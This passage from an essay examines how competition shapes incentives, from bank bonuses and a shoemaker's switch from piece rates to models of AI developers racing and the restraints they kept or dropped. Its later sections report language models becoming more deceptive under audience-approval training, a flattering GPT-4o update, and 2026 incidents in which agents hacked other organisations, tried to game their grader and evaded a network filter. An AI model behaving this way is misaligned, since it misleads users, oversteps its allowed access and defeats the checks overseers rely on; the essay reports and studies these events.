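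Cuñat and Guadalupe cite a study by Glenn Hubbard and Darius Palia, which found that when American banks were deregulated in the 1980s, chief executives' fixed pay rose but the link between their pay and performance did not change significantly. Bénabou and Tirole report that a later study by Cuñat and Guadalupe, of two deregulations in American banking and finance, found that fixed pay fell and variable pay rose.

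These studies begin with competition for customers, while *Bonus Culture* is about competition for staff. Bénabou and Tirole argue that the two usually increase together. For example, a bank that enters a new region needs local managers as well as depositors. They cite further research by Cuñat and Guadalupe on American executives, which found that competition from imports widened the pay gaps between ranks and raised the reward for talent. This supports the idea that firms under pressure compete harder for able managers, but it doesn't show that they use bonuses to identify them.

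The pay studies also don't measure what happened to the work that went unmeasured. Evidence on that comes mostly from finance, and it is much weaker. Investment banks lost staff to hedge funds and private equity firms, which paid more, and some banks began to offer their own traders similar terms. At the largest of these banks, trading on their own account grew from less than 20 per cent of revenue in 1998 to 45 per cent in 2006. Sandy Weill, a former head of Citigroup, described the pressure to the official inquiry into the financial crisis: "Well, this one's doing it, so how can I not do it". He thought managing risk had become less important at many companies as a result.

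In a 2013 survey of finance workers in the United States and Britain, 26 per cent believed their employer's pay scheme encouraged them to compromise ethical standards or break the law. These accounts fit the theory, but a boom in which everyone took more risks could also explain them. The survey records opinions rather than conduct.

### Practices that lower costs

Competition for customers can also spread practices that a firm's owner would prefer to avoid. *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?* (Shleifer, 2004) assumes that owners value ethical conduct but, as with most things they value, give up less income for it when they are poorer. Suppose one shoe factory starts employing children because they cost less. It can then lower its prices, and other factories have to lower theirs to keep their customers. Their owners' incomes fall, so they become less willing to pay for adult labour.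 In a fully competitive market, those who refuse to employ children go out of business.

Shleifer argues that people often blame greed for such practices, although competition would spread them even among owners who dislike them. He also applies this argument to corruption. An importer who bribes an official instead of paying a higher tariff has lower costs than an honest rival and can charge less. A bribe for a permit that the importer is entitled to anyway raises costs, so this kind of corruption does not spread through price competition. It may still spread if officials have to buy their posts and only those who collect the most bribes can afford them.

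His examples also include executive pay and company accounts. During the technology boom of the late 1990s, a company with a high share price could buy other companies with its shares and raise money cheaply. A manager who could talk up the price was therefore valuable to shareholders even without increasing profits, and companies bid against each other for such people. Companies that reported their earnings conservatively risked being bought by rivals that did not. The share price was the measured output, and competition rewarded those who raised it, regardless of how they did so.

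Shleifer expects appeals to conscience to work best on firms that face little competition. Protesters may persuade Nike to avoid child labour, because its brand earns it enough to bear the cost, but an unknown subcontractor doesn't earn enough to do the same. Consumers may eventually turn against child labour, but he expects most to buy the cheaper shoes until then, and the firms that avoided child labour may have closed by that time. Even so, he expects competition to improve conduct in the long run, because it makes societies richer and richer people are more willing to pay for good conduct. His article does not measure how far any of these practices spread, so both its pessimistic and its optimistic claims rest on reasoning and examples.

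In *The Morality of Markets*, Dewatripont and Tirole (2023) dispute the general claim that competition erodes ethics. They prove that, under their assumptions, intense competition does not erode the ethics of profitable suppliers who judge conduct by its consequences. But it may lower the standards of highly ethical suppliers and of non-profit organisations. Their disagreement with Shleifer seems to come partly from different views of how owners think about ethics. For Shleifer, owners buy good conduct out of income, so they buy less of it whenever their income falls.

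Two studies give firmer evidence of a related danger, which arises when customers themselves want a lower standard. *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) examined the agencies that companies pay to rate their bonds. Moody's and Standard & Poor's had long dominated this business, but a third agency, Fitch, gained a substantial share. As Fitch grew, the other two gave higher ratings, and their ratings predicted defaults less accurately.

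*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 testing stations. Stations with more competitors nearby passed more vehicles and were more likely to lose the customers they failed. The study did not assign competition at random, but most drivers want to pass and could choose where to have their vehicles tested. The prospect of repeat business therefore gave stations a strong incentive to be lenient, whether or not anyone's pay scheme changed.

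### A shoemaker that gave up piece rates

Competition can also lead a firm to weaken its incentives. Freeman and Kleiner (2005), in *The Last American Shoe Manufacturers*, studied a company they call Big Foot, which made work shoes and sports boots in two factories in the American Midwest. Imports rose from 13 per cent of the shoes sold in the United States in 1966 to almost 97 per cent in 2001. To survive, Big Foot decided to offer many more styles and make them in smaller quantities. It concluded that its piece rates hindered this change, and in the early 1990s it moved its workers to hourly pay.

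Piece rates made it expensive to introduce a new shoe. Each time the work changed, an engineer had to time it and Big Foot had to agree on a new rate with the union. The company had let many old rates stand after improved methods made the work easier. By 1991 its workers were earning about $20 an hour, while the going wage in the area was closer to $10 or $11. They also wasted leather, kept large piles of it beside their machines so they would never run out, and had many accidents because they rushed.

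Piece rates also may not have led people to produce as much as they could. A worker who finds a faster method may hide it, because the company will lower the rate once it notices. Big Foot announced that each worker's future hourly wage would depend on their piece-rate earnings over 26 weeks. Freeman and Kleiner estimate that output during this period was 12 to 14 per cent higher than normal, perhaps because workers no longer feared a rate cut or because they were working harder to earn a better wage. A later analysis of the same company with different controls found no such rise, so this evidence is uncertain.

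Productivity fell by about 6 per cent after the change from piece rates to hourly pay. This was a much smaller loss than the 17 or 18 per cent among tree planters and windscreen installers, partly because Freeman and Kleiner counted all production staff, including people who moved materials around and had never earned a piece rate. Meanwhile, the company cut waste, had fewer accidents and dismissed its quality inspectors. It introduced about 13 new styles a year instead of 6. The money left from each pair of shoes after paying for labour and materials rose by about 30 per cent.

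Freeman and Kleiner also estimated how Big Foot would have performed in 1996 if it had kept its piece rates. The table gives their results in millions of dollars.

| | Actual, with hourly pay | Estimate, with piece rates |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 135.1 | 137.6 |
| Labour | 19.6 | 23.4 |
| Materials | 50.5 | 56.4 |
| Insurance for injured workers | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| Left after these costs | 64.7 | 56.2 |

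Higher productivity under piece rates would have added $8.1 million to revenue, but the company would have lost $5.6 million of that by introducing fewer styles. Costs were also lower under hourly pay, which left the company $8.5 million better off overall than it would have been under piece rates.

Part of this gain came at the workers' expense. Big Foot paid new recruits barely half of what piece-rate workers had earned, and Freeman and Kleiner estimate that this saved about $2 million. Excluding all $3.8 million saved on labour, the gain from hourly pay is still $4.7 million. That figure depends heavily on the estimate for materials, which assumes they would have cost the same share of revenue in 1996 as in 1989.

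Big Foot also reorganised its production lines, started a safety programme and replaced managers who disliked the new system, so the study can't separate the effect of hourly pay from the effects of these changes. Freeman and Kleiner think this is still the right comparison, because the company never meant to change pay alone. But the result then supports a combination of weak incentives and flexible production, and it can't show that weak incentives would have benefited the company in the old factory.

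### The decline of piece rates

Big Foot was one of the last large American shoemakers to make this change. Helper, Kleiner and Wang (2010), in *Analyzing Compensation Methods in Manufacturing*, report that about 90 per cent of workers in the industry earned piece rates in the 1940s and fewer than 25 per cent by the late 1990s. In American manufacturing as a whole, most workers earned piece rates in the late nineteenth century, but only 14 per cent did by the 1980s and fewer than 5 per cent by 2003. These figures come from different surveys, so they show the direction of the change better than its exact size.

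Helper and colleagues think piece rates declined because manufacturers changed what they wanted from their workers. A manufacturer that makes the same part for years can use a piece rate to get as many as possible. One that makes many products to order wants the exact number its customers need, since surplus stock costs money and may go out of date. It also wants workers to notice faults and suggest improvements, which takes time away from piece-rate work. Inspectors and engineers could look after quality instead, but workers often see problems that an engineer would miss.

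They examined Big Foot again, along with a car parts manufacturer they call Small Parts. By the late 1990s Small Parts was introducing or redesigning about 50 products a year. Its workers disliked new products because they earned less while learning to make them. At its Boston plant the company replaced piece rates with hourly pay plus a usually small bonus that depended on the performance of the whole plant. The bonus is a weak incentive, since a single worker can do little to change the plant's performance.

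Output per person fell at both companies, but Helper and colleagues estimate that profits per employee rose by about 18 per cent at Big Foot and 21 per cent at the Boston plant. Both companies also spent less on materials relative to output, and Big Foot's production came closer to its plans. Their estimate of the fall in output at Big Foot is larger than Freeman and Kleiner's 6 per cent, but the two figures are not directly comparable because Helper and colleagues let the effect vary over time. There is only weak evidence that different kinds of people joined after the change. Staff hired later at Small Parts reported slightly more teamwork and slightly less success in meeting production targets, but these differences could be due to chance.

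The history of a single company can't show whether piece rates generally help firms survive. Freeman and Kleiner used census records to follow the 766 American factories making men's and women's shoes in 1967. Only 84 were still open in 1992. Factories were more likely to close if labour took a large share of revenue or if they employed many people away from the production line. Piece-rate factories tend to have both features, but the census did not record how factories paid their workers, and high labour costs would threaten any shoemaker facing cheap imports. Freeman and Kleiner also note that Safelite, the best-known success for piece rates, filed for protection from its creditors in 2000. High productivity did not prevent this, though the pay scheme may not have been the cause.

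As factories gave up piece rates, offices were adding bonuses, so incentives did not weaken everywhere. According to research by Thomas Lemieux and colleagues that Bénabou and Tirole cite, the share of American jobs with some kind of performance pay rose from 38 to 45 per cent between the late 1970s and the 1990s, and from 45 to 60 per cent among salaried jobs.

### What buyers can see and where staff can go

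These cases differ mainly in who is harmed by neglected work. Wasted leather, injuries and unsold shoes appeared in Big Foot's own accounts within months. More than two-thirds of its customers also told a survey that the number of styles mattered when they decided where to buy. When a credit agency is too generous or a testing station passes a dirty car, the paying customer gets exactly what he or she wanted. Investors bear most of the cost of generous ratings, and everyone nearby breathes the car's fumes.

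Competition therefore tends to work against weak incentives when buyers see only measured output, as when someone chooses an AI system by its published test scores. It can favour them when poor quality, inflexibility or waste reduces the firm's own profits soon enough. A bank that takes reckless risks may report excellent profits for years, and a careful rival may lose its staff and investors before the risks go wrong. None of these studies tested this explanation directly by varying what buyers could see, so it fits the cases but is not an established result.

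It also leaves out competition for staff. In *Bonus Culture*, the firm itself loses out when its staff neglect unmeasured work, but it still pays too large a bonus because its able workers would otherwise leave. Big Foot faced severe competition from other shoemakers but hardly any competition for its workers. They were earning far more than the local wage, and full-time employment in American shoemaking fell by 88 per cent between 1966 and 2001, so few of them could have found another factory willing to pay them by the piece. The company also protected its existing staff by basing their new hourly wages on their previous earnings. By contrast, an investment bank that tried to weaken its traders' bonuses in 2006 would have lost them to hedge funds.

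## Models and experiments of AI developers racing each other

AI developers compete for staff, as those banks did, but they may also be racing for a prize that only one of them can win. Many expect huge rewards for whoever first builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Testing a system thoroughly or training it cautiously takes time and money that could be spent on reaching AGI sooner. Researchers have used mathematical models, a game played by volunteers, and small language models trained in simulated markets to study whether developers would keep such restraints. None of this work observes a real developer, so it can show where certain incentives lead but not what any company has done.

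### Speed and safety from one budget

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety lowers the risk of "doom", a catastrophe that harms every firm no matter which firm causes it. They find that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts part of the pool from safety to speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

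A small calculation shows one way this can happen. It has the same trade-off, but its formulas and numbers are invented and simpler than theirs. Suppose a firm's chance of being first equals its share of the industry's spending on speed, and the risk of disaster equals the fraction of its budget that the winner spent on speed. A safe success is worth 100 to the winner and nothing to the others, and a disaster costs every firm 100. If the industry spent its whole budget on speed, AGI would arrive in 20 months on average, and spending half as much would double the wait. Each firm chooses its speed to maximise

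X / (X + 0.05) × v,

where X is the rate per year at which AGI arrives, and v is the firm's average payoff when it does, counting both winning and losing. The first factor discounts the future by 5 per cent a year.

| Number of firms | Share of budget spent on speed (also the risk of disaster) | Average wait in years | Average payoff to each firm on arrival | Risk of disaster if every budget doubles |
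|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.7% | 12.2 | 73 | 10.9% |
| 2 | 21.9% | 7.6 | 17 | 21.2% |
| 3 | 25.0% | 6.7 | 0 | 25.0% |
| 6 | 28.1% | 5.9 | −16 | 28.7% |

A single firm spends on speed only to get the prize earlier. Once it has a rival, it also spends on speed to win the prize before the rival does, which is worth a lot to the firm but nothing to the industry as a whole. Each firm also ignores the harm that a disaster would do to the others. Six firms still spend most of their budgets on safety in this example, because a disaster hurts the winner too.

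Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also identify a critical market size above which firms still race, even though achieving AGI then has a negative expected value instead of a positive one. In the example, the critical size is three firms. With six, a firm gets 44 on average if it wins and loses 28 if another firm does, so its average payoff from the arrival of AGI is -16. It would prefer that nobody built AGI, but if it dropped out, the other five would continue, and it would still face the risk of disaster with no chance of winning. Dziuda gives the same explanation in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she works. According to the article, this also helps explain why some heads of AI companies warn about the technology while pushing hard to develop it.

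Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on risk depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical size. In the example, this is because firms' preferences about when AGI arrives depend on how many are competing. With one or two firms, each wants AGI soon and spends on speed partly out of impatience. Bigger budgets shorten the wait anyway, so firms put a larger share into safety. With six firms, each holds back slightly on speed because slower progress postpones an expected loss. If all the budgets double, AGI arrives soon whatever one firm does, so holding back achieves less and firms spend a larger share on speed. The changes in the table are small, and their size depends on the invented numbers.

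The result about splitting resources assumes that total resources are fixed. A new developer that brings its own investors increases both total resources and the number of firms, and these two changes can affect risk differently.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models players who each decide whether to deploy now or wait. The risk of catastrophe enters every player's payoff and cancels out of this decision, so making the catastrophe worse does not slow the race. The risk cancels only if a player faces the same danger whether it deploys first or a rival does. In the budget example, however, a winning firm can reduce the danger by having spent more on safety, so a worse disaster would make firms more careful. How much fear of a catastrophe restrains developers thus depends on whether they think their own care reduces the danger.

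*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models a race between two countries, exactly one of which will develop AGI. Each chooses between a baseline pace and a faster one that neglects risk. If being first is worth more than the perceived risks of hurrying, both are likely to hurry. If the perceived risks are greater, they may still hurry, but cooperation becomes more stable. The countries can get stuck hurrying because neither gains by slowing down alone, even though both would gain by slowing down together. The model assumes that AGI is certain to arrive and that both countries see the same benefits and risks, though much of the argument about racing is over these assumptions.

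### Two rivals or many

More competitors do not always weaken restraint. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion a year before the joint paper. In his model, each developer decides how loosely to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger, but if any developer loosens them past an unknown threshold, disaster strikes everyone. A developer that is stricter than its loosest rival gives up some chance of winning without making anyone safer. All developers therefore end up with the same restrictions, and only the most reckless developer's preferences determine which levels of restriction can last.

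For restrictions to hold at a given level, the pressure to loosen them,

α × (N − 1)π / (N(N + π)),

must be no greater than the percentage fall in the chance of survival when restrictions loosen by 1 per cent. Here N is the number of developers, π is the value of winning to the most reckless one as a fraction of its loss in a disaster, and α measures how much a stronger technology improves the chance of winning. With π at 0.5 and α at 1, the pressure is 0.100 for two developers, 0.073 for five and 0.043 for ten. In a field of ten, a slightly stronger technology rarely changes who wins, but loosening the restrictions still endangers the developer that does it. By this formula, a third developer reduces the pressure only if π is below 1, meaning that the most reckless developer fears disaster more than it values winning.

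If α is large enough, every developer drops all restrictions, even when the prize is tiny compared with the loss. Everyone dropping all restrictions is also always an equilibrium, because once all the others have done so, a developer that keeps its own restrictions protects nobody. Polborn mentions an argument that players would settle on the safest equilibrium available, but this requires them to trust each other to choose it.

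Polborn worked on both models, so the different results must come from their assumptions. The earlier model assumes that restrictions use up no scarce resources, that timing doesn't matter, and that the least careful developer sets the risk for everyone. The number of companies in a race is therefore not enough to predict whether they will keep their restraints.

### Knowing a rival's position

A developer might find restraint easier if it knew that its rivals were far behind. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which each team has a random skill level between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of skill minus safety wins. Its project succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures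 the enmity between teams. When µ is large, skill affects the race more, so a team gains less by skimping on safety.

Suppose first that nobody knows how skilled any team is, including their own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning is worth se more than letting a rival win. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the one case in n where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when

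s = µ / (en),

or at full safety if this is above 1. More teams and more enmity therefore both reduce safety.

A team that knows only its own skill skimps on safety when that skill is low. If all skill levels are public, the leader's safety equals its lead over the second team divided by e, capped at full safety. The table gives the risk of disaster with two teams, calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas.

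| Importance of skill (µ) | Enmity (e) | Nobody knows any skill level | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

In every row, the risk is lowest when teams know neither their own skill nor their rivals'. Knowing a rival's skill as well as one's own can raise or lower the risk. When teams know only their own skill, the winner takes a large risk only if all the teams are weak, which becomes unlikely as µ grows. When skill levels are public, two strong teams with similar skill will also take risks. Adding teams usually raises the risk. In the second row, going from two teams to five raises the risk under complete ignorance from zero to 60 per cent.

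Armstrong and colleagues assumed that the team with the best combination of skill and low safety always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. In their model of two states, the chance that state i beats state j is

1 / (1 + exp(−m(kᵢ − kⱼ))),

where k is skill minus safety and m is the decisiveness of the race. At m = 0 the winner is random. At m = 6, a lead of 0.1 gives a 65 per cent chance of winning, and a lead of 0.5 gives 95 per cent. Greater decisiveness usually makes the race more dangerous, because cutting safety is then more likely to change who wins.

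When Emery-Xu and colleagues' model includes luck, public knowledge of states' skill is more dangerous than private knowledge only if decisiveness is high, meaning that luck has little effect on who wins. In one of their examples, the order switches at a decisiveness of m = 6. States that learn they are far apart in skill compete less, while states that learn they are close cut safety to get ahead. If luck plays a large part, even close rivals gain little by cutting safety, so the benefit of discovering a wide gap outweighs the danger of discovering a narrow one. Knowing nobody's skill, including one's own, remains at least as safe as knowing only one's own. They also find that states invest less in safety if the loser's tests can cause a disaster as well as the winner's, since each state then gets only part of the benefit of its own care.

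Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their model with the missile race of the 1950s. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The Americans responded by rapidly building more missiles. By 1961, when they learned of their mistake, they had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The researchers chose this case as an illustration, so it doesn't test the model.

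Published test scores give AI developers some idea of how they compare with each other. According to these models, restraint should be easier to keep when the scores reveal a wide gap, but scores showing that two developers are level could undermine it.

### A race game with volunteers

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in such a race. Participants recruited online were paired, and each played a company developing a technology. Each round, both players chose a safe or an unsafe move. A safe move took a player forward 1 step and an unsafe one 1.5 steps. An unsafe move also had a higher immediate payoff, 2.4 instead of 1 against a safe rival and 2 instead of 0.6 against an unsafe one. After the fifth round the game could end at any time, and it lasted nine rounds on average.

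The player who was further ahead at the end won 100, and players who were level shared it. But a winner, unlike a loser, could suffer a setback and lose all their earnings from the game. The chance of a setback was the fraction of the winner's moves that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent.

These rules strongly reward being slightly less safe than one's rival. Suppose the game lasts nine rounds, the cap is 90 per cent and the rival always plays safe. A player who always plays safe earns 59, including half the prize. Making one unsafe move wins the whole prize but carries a 10 per cent chance of a setback, which brings the player's expected earnings to 99. Participants often chose unsafe moves, even with the highest cap.

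Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main hypotheses before the experiment, and the results supported neither. They expected less unsafe play with a cap of 90 per cent than with one of 60 per cent, but found no significant difference. They also expected participants' attitudes to risk, measured beforehand, to predict unsafe play, but found that they did not. They added the 10 per cent cap later.

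They then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The clearest was that players responded to their rival's moves. Among players who had just played safe and were level in the race, the odds of an unsafe move were nearly twice as high if the rival had just played unsafe. Players who began with an unsafe move also tended to play unsafe later, although this pattern was only marginally significant in the most detailed analysis.

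The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just played safe, each step a player was ahead reduced their odds of making an unsafe move by about a quarter, but this result was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. For a player who had just made an unsafe move against a safe rival, the estimates instead link a bigger lead to slightly more unsafe play.

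Fernández Domingos and Han chose these analyses after their planned tests had failed, so the patterns need confirming in a new experiment. The patterns do not establish cause and effect, because each move depended on the whole history of the game. The experiment also cannot show how much unsafe play competition caused, since every participant had a rival. The results still suggest that some people accept the disadvantage of playing safe only while their rival plays safe too. However, setbacks in this game harmed only the player who took the risk, and people might act differently if their risks could also harm others.

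### Language models trained to win an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, examined how competition for customers might affect an AI system itself. They trained two small language models, Qwen and Llama, each with about 8 billion parameters, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two competing messages. Another language model played 20 people with different biographies, commenting on the messages and choosing between them as each person. One training method taught the model to write messages like the winning one. A second method also taught it to predict the audience's comments.

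El and Zou report that a 6.3 per cent increase in sales came with a 14.0 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, and a 4.9 per cent gain in votes with 22.3 per cent more disinformation and 12.5 per cent more populist rhetoric. On social media, a 7.5 per cent gain in engagement came with 188.6 per cent more disinformation and 16.3 per cent more encouragement of harmful behaviour. The gains are actually percentage points above an even split in contests with the untrained model. Their results show that the sales and election figures pair gains from one training run with harms from another. The table instead gives gains and harms that both come from the second training method. False claims are those that a third language model flagged as misrepresentation or disinformation.

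| Task | Model | Contests won against the untrained model | Messages with false claims before training | Messages with false claims after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

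False claims became more common in five of the six cases, even though El and Zou had instructed the models to be truthful. In one pitch, a trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description did not mention the material. Some of the percentage increases are large only because false claims were rare to begin with. The 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing was an increase from about 23 misleading pitches to 27 among 1,024 products. In the sixth case, Llama on social media, the model won more contests while making fewer false claims.

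The results also depended on the simulated audience. When El and Zou described its members by facts such as age, education and income instead of with biographies, sales deception and populist rhetoric still rose, by an average of 18 and 19 per cent respectively. Election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly. El and Zou checked one result with real people, who preferred the trained Llama's sales text in 520 of 925 comparisons. This confirms that the training made the text more persuasive, but it doesn't show that deception was the reason.

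El and Zou trained each model towards the audience's approval, as a proxy for a good message, and guarded against false claims only with an instruction. No developer in the experiment had to decide whether to keep a restraint. El and Zou did not test how many more contests a model would lose if its training also penalised false claims, so the experiment cannot show how much honesty would disadvantage a company. They cite Kaczér and colleagues, who found that a KL penalty reduced misbehaviour caused by training on harmful examples, but also reduced performance. El and Zou also note that real users can draw on outside knowledge and penalise fabricated claims, in which case honesty might disadvantage a company less than it would with their simulated audience.

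## Which restraints AI developers have kept and which they have dropped

A company can hold back in several ways, although the models of races between developers treat caution as a single quantity that it can raise or lower. It can limit how hard training pushes a system towards a proxy, which is mild optimisation in the strict sense. It can train the system as hard as it likes and then not release it, which doesn't make the system any less optimised. Or it can publicly promise to hold back if certain conditions arise, which puts it at no competitive disadvantage until it has to act on the promise.

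### The KL penalty in published training recipes

Most early methods for training a language model on human preferences included a KL penalty, which lowers the model's reward as it departs from its reference policy. *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI applied the penalty to every token (a word or part of a word) that the model wrote, to keep it from over-optimising a reward model built from people's rankings of answers. The method still produced large gains. Wang and colleagues note that human raters preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to a 175-billion-parameter model that lacked comparable training.

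Developers began to relax the penalty when they started training "reasoning" models, which write out long chains of working before they answer. Much of this training uses mathematics and programming problems, whose answers a rule can check. The Chinese developer DeepSeek kept only a light penalty when it trained R1-Zero this way, and every 400 steps it replaced the reference policy with the latest version of the model. The model could therefore move far from its original behaviour, as long as it did so gradually.

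Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DAPO*, a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, removed the KL penalty. They argue that training on human preferences should adjust a model without moving it far from where it began, but that a model learning to reason at length will move far anyway, so the restriction is unnecessary. They rewarded the model using a rule that checked its final answer, because models can exploit learned rewards. The model scored 50 per cent on a difficult American mathematics competition, compared with 30 per cent for a plain version of an earlier method. They report how much several other changes added to this score but give no separate figure for removing the penalty, so the result shows that training can succeed without it, but not that removing it helped.

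Yu and colleagues also loosened a second restraint, the limit on how much the model may change in one training step. Under the usual setting, training stops rewarding an increase in a token's probability once it has risen by a fifth. A token with a probability of 1 per cent can then rise only to about 1.2 per cent in a step, while the limit does not hold back a token that is already likely. They raised the limit from 20 to 28 per cent because the old one discouraged the model from trying unlikely tokens, as the KL penalty also does.

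Other developers gave more practical reasons. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, trained without the penalty and noted that this leaves one fewer setting to tune and saves memory and computation. Calculating the penalty requires a second copy of the model, frozen at its starting point. For a model with 32 billion parameters stored at two bytes each, that copy takes up 64 gigabytes. The French company Mistral AI (2025), in *Magistral*, reported that its model moved far from the frozen copy even with the penalty, and judged that keeping the copy wasn't worth the computation. When the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, published the recipe for its Olmo 3 models in late 2025, it described leaving out the penalty as common practice.

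But some developers still use the KL penalty for some tasks. DeepSeek-AI (2025) reported in *DeepSeek-V3.2* that the best penalty strength varies by subject, and that in mathematics a weak penalty or none can give better results. This fits the results of Ackermann and colleagues, whose models needed the penalty much less when a fixed rule checked the answers. Wang and colleagues' 2026 method also has no KL penalty, but it still measures how far the model has moved from its starting point and uses that distance to set how much to distrust the proxy.

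None of these developers said that competition led them to drop the penalty. Competition may have made them keener to save memory and raise scores, but they would have had reason to do both anyway. They also dropped it mainly where rewards were easy to check and the penalty gave the least protection, although such rewards can still be incomplete. The leading American companies do not publish these settings for their best models, so outsiders can't tell how much restraint of this kind remains in them.

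### An update that rewarded flattery

A developer can also weaken a restraint by changing the rewards it uses in training. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and the new version flattered its users. It praised poor ideas, encouraged people's anger and endorsed impulsive decisions. OpenAI (2025) explained in *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

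Before the launch, the model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and users in small trials seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers thought its manner was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery to weigh against the good results. It launched the model anyway and later called that decision a mistake.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later. The episode embarrassed the company and forced it to restore the old version, but it gave no estimate of its losses. Users who acted on bad advice were also harmed, and nobody has measured that harm. OpenAI said that it would in future treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a launch even when test results looked good, which gives more weight to qualities that the tests do not measure.

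The training used users' approval as a proxy, and that approval was also part of the evidence that the product would succeed, so a company competing for users had a reason to train for it. El and Zou's simulated audiences created similar pressure. But OpenAI didn't blame competition for the GPT-4o update, and customers can punish a fault they notice. The model's flattery was so crude that people complained within days, though subtler flattery that users enjoyed might have lasted much longer.

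### Pauses in training

The training pauses of 2026 followed a more serious failure. In July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes how a swarm of these agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the "grader" that scored their work. Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, one of OpenAI's closest competitors.

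Anthropic, Meta and Google had the same problem as OpenAI. Each acknowledged between late July and mid-September that its models had broken into other organisations during tests, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

OpenAI and Anthropic responded by stopping some of their training. *Path to Astra* (2026) describes OpenAI's August pauses, and *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes Anthropic's. The table also includes two later pauses.

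| Developer and month | What it stopped | How long for |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, August | Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic, August | Reinforcement learning in higher-risk simulated environments | Several weeks |
| OpenAI, September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Until it was confident in additional safeguards |
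| Anthropic, November | The start of pretraining for its next model | At least six weeks, until January 2027 |

OpenAI paused training again in September, only about three weeks after restarting its largest run. Press Trust of India (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* that on 20 September an agent in a training run had slipped past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. The August safeguards had not been enough to prevent this. It is unclear how long the second pause lasted, because OpenAI set a condition for resuming instead of a date.

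A pause postpones optimisation but doesn't necessarily make it milder. If a company resumes with the same reward and the same amount of training, the model will face the same pressure a few weeks later. The effect of a pause therefore depends on what the company changes during it. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic is improving its reinforcement learning environments and its pretraining data. Before it adopts important new training methods, it is also assessing whether they are safe and whether people can still monitor the resulting models. Most of this work improves the proxy or the supervision. Rejecting an effective training method as too risky would be closer to mild optimisation, but Anthropic has not said whether it has rejected any.

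Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of training, in which a model learns from a vast amount of text. Anthropic delayed it to protect the new model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and to improve its alignment (how closely it behaves as its makers intend). ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Amodei said no particular incident had caused the delay and that he would extend it if safety work had not progressed enough by January.

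Amodei called a six-week delay substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is about half of a three-month lead. A delay also gives up more progress when research is faster. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimated after a review inside Anthropic that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as the year before. At that rate, a six-week delay gives up as much progress as a 12-week delay would have a year earlier. METR's range for the speed-up was 1.3 to 3 times, which gives about 8 to 18 weeks.

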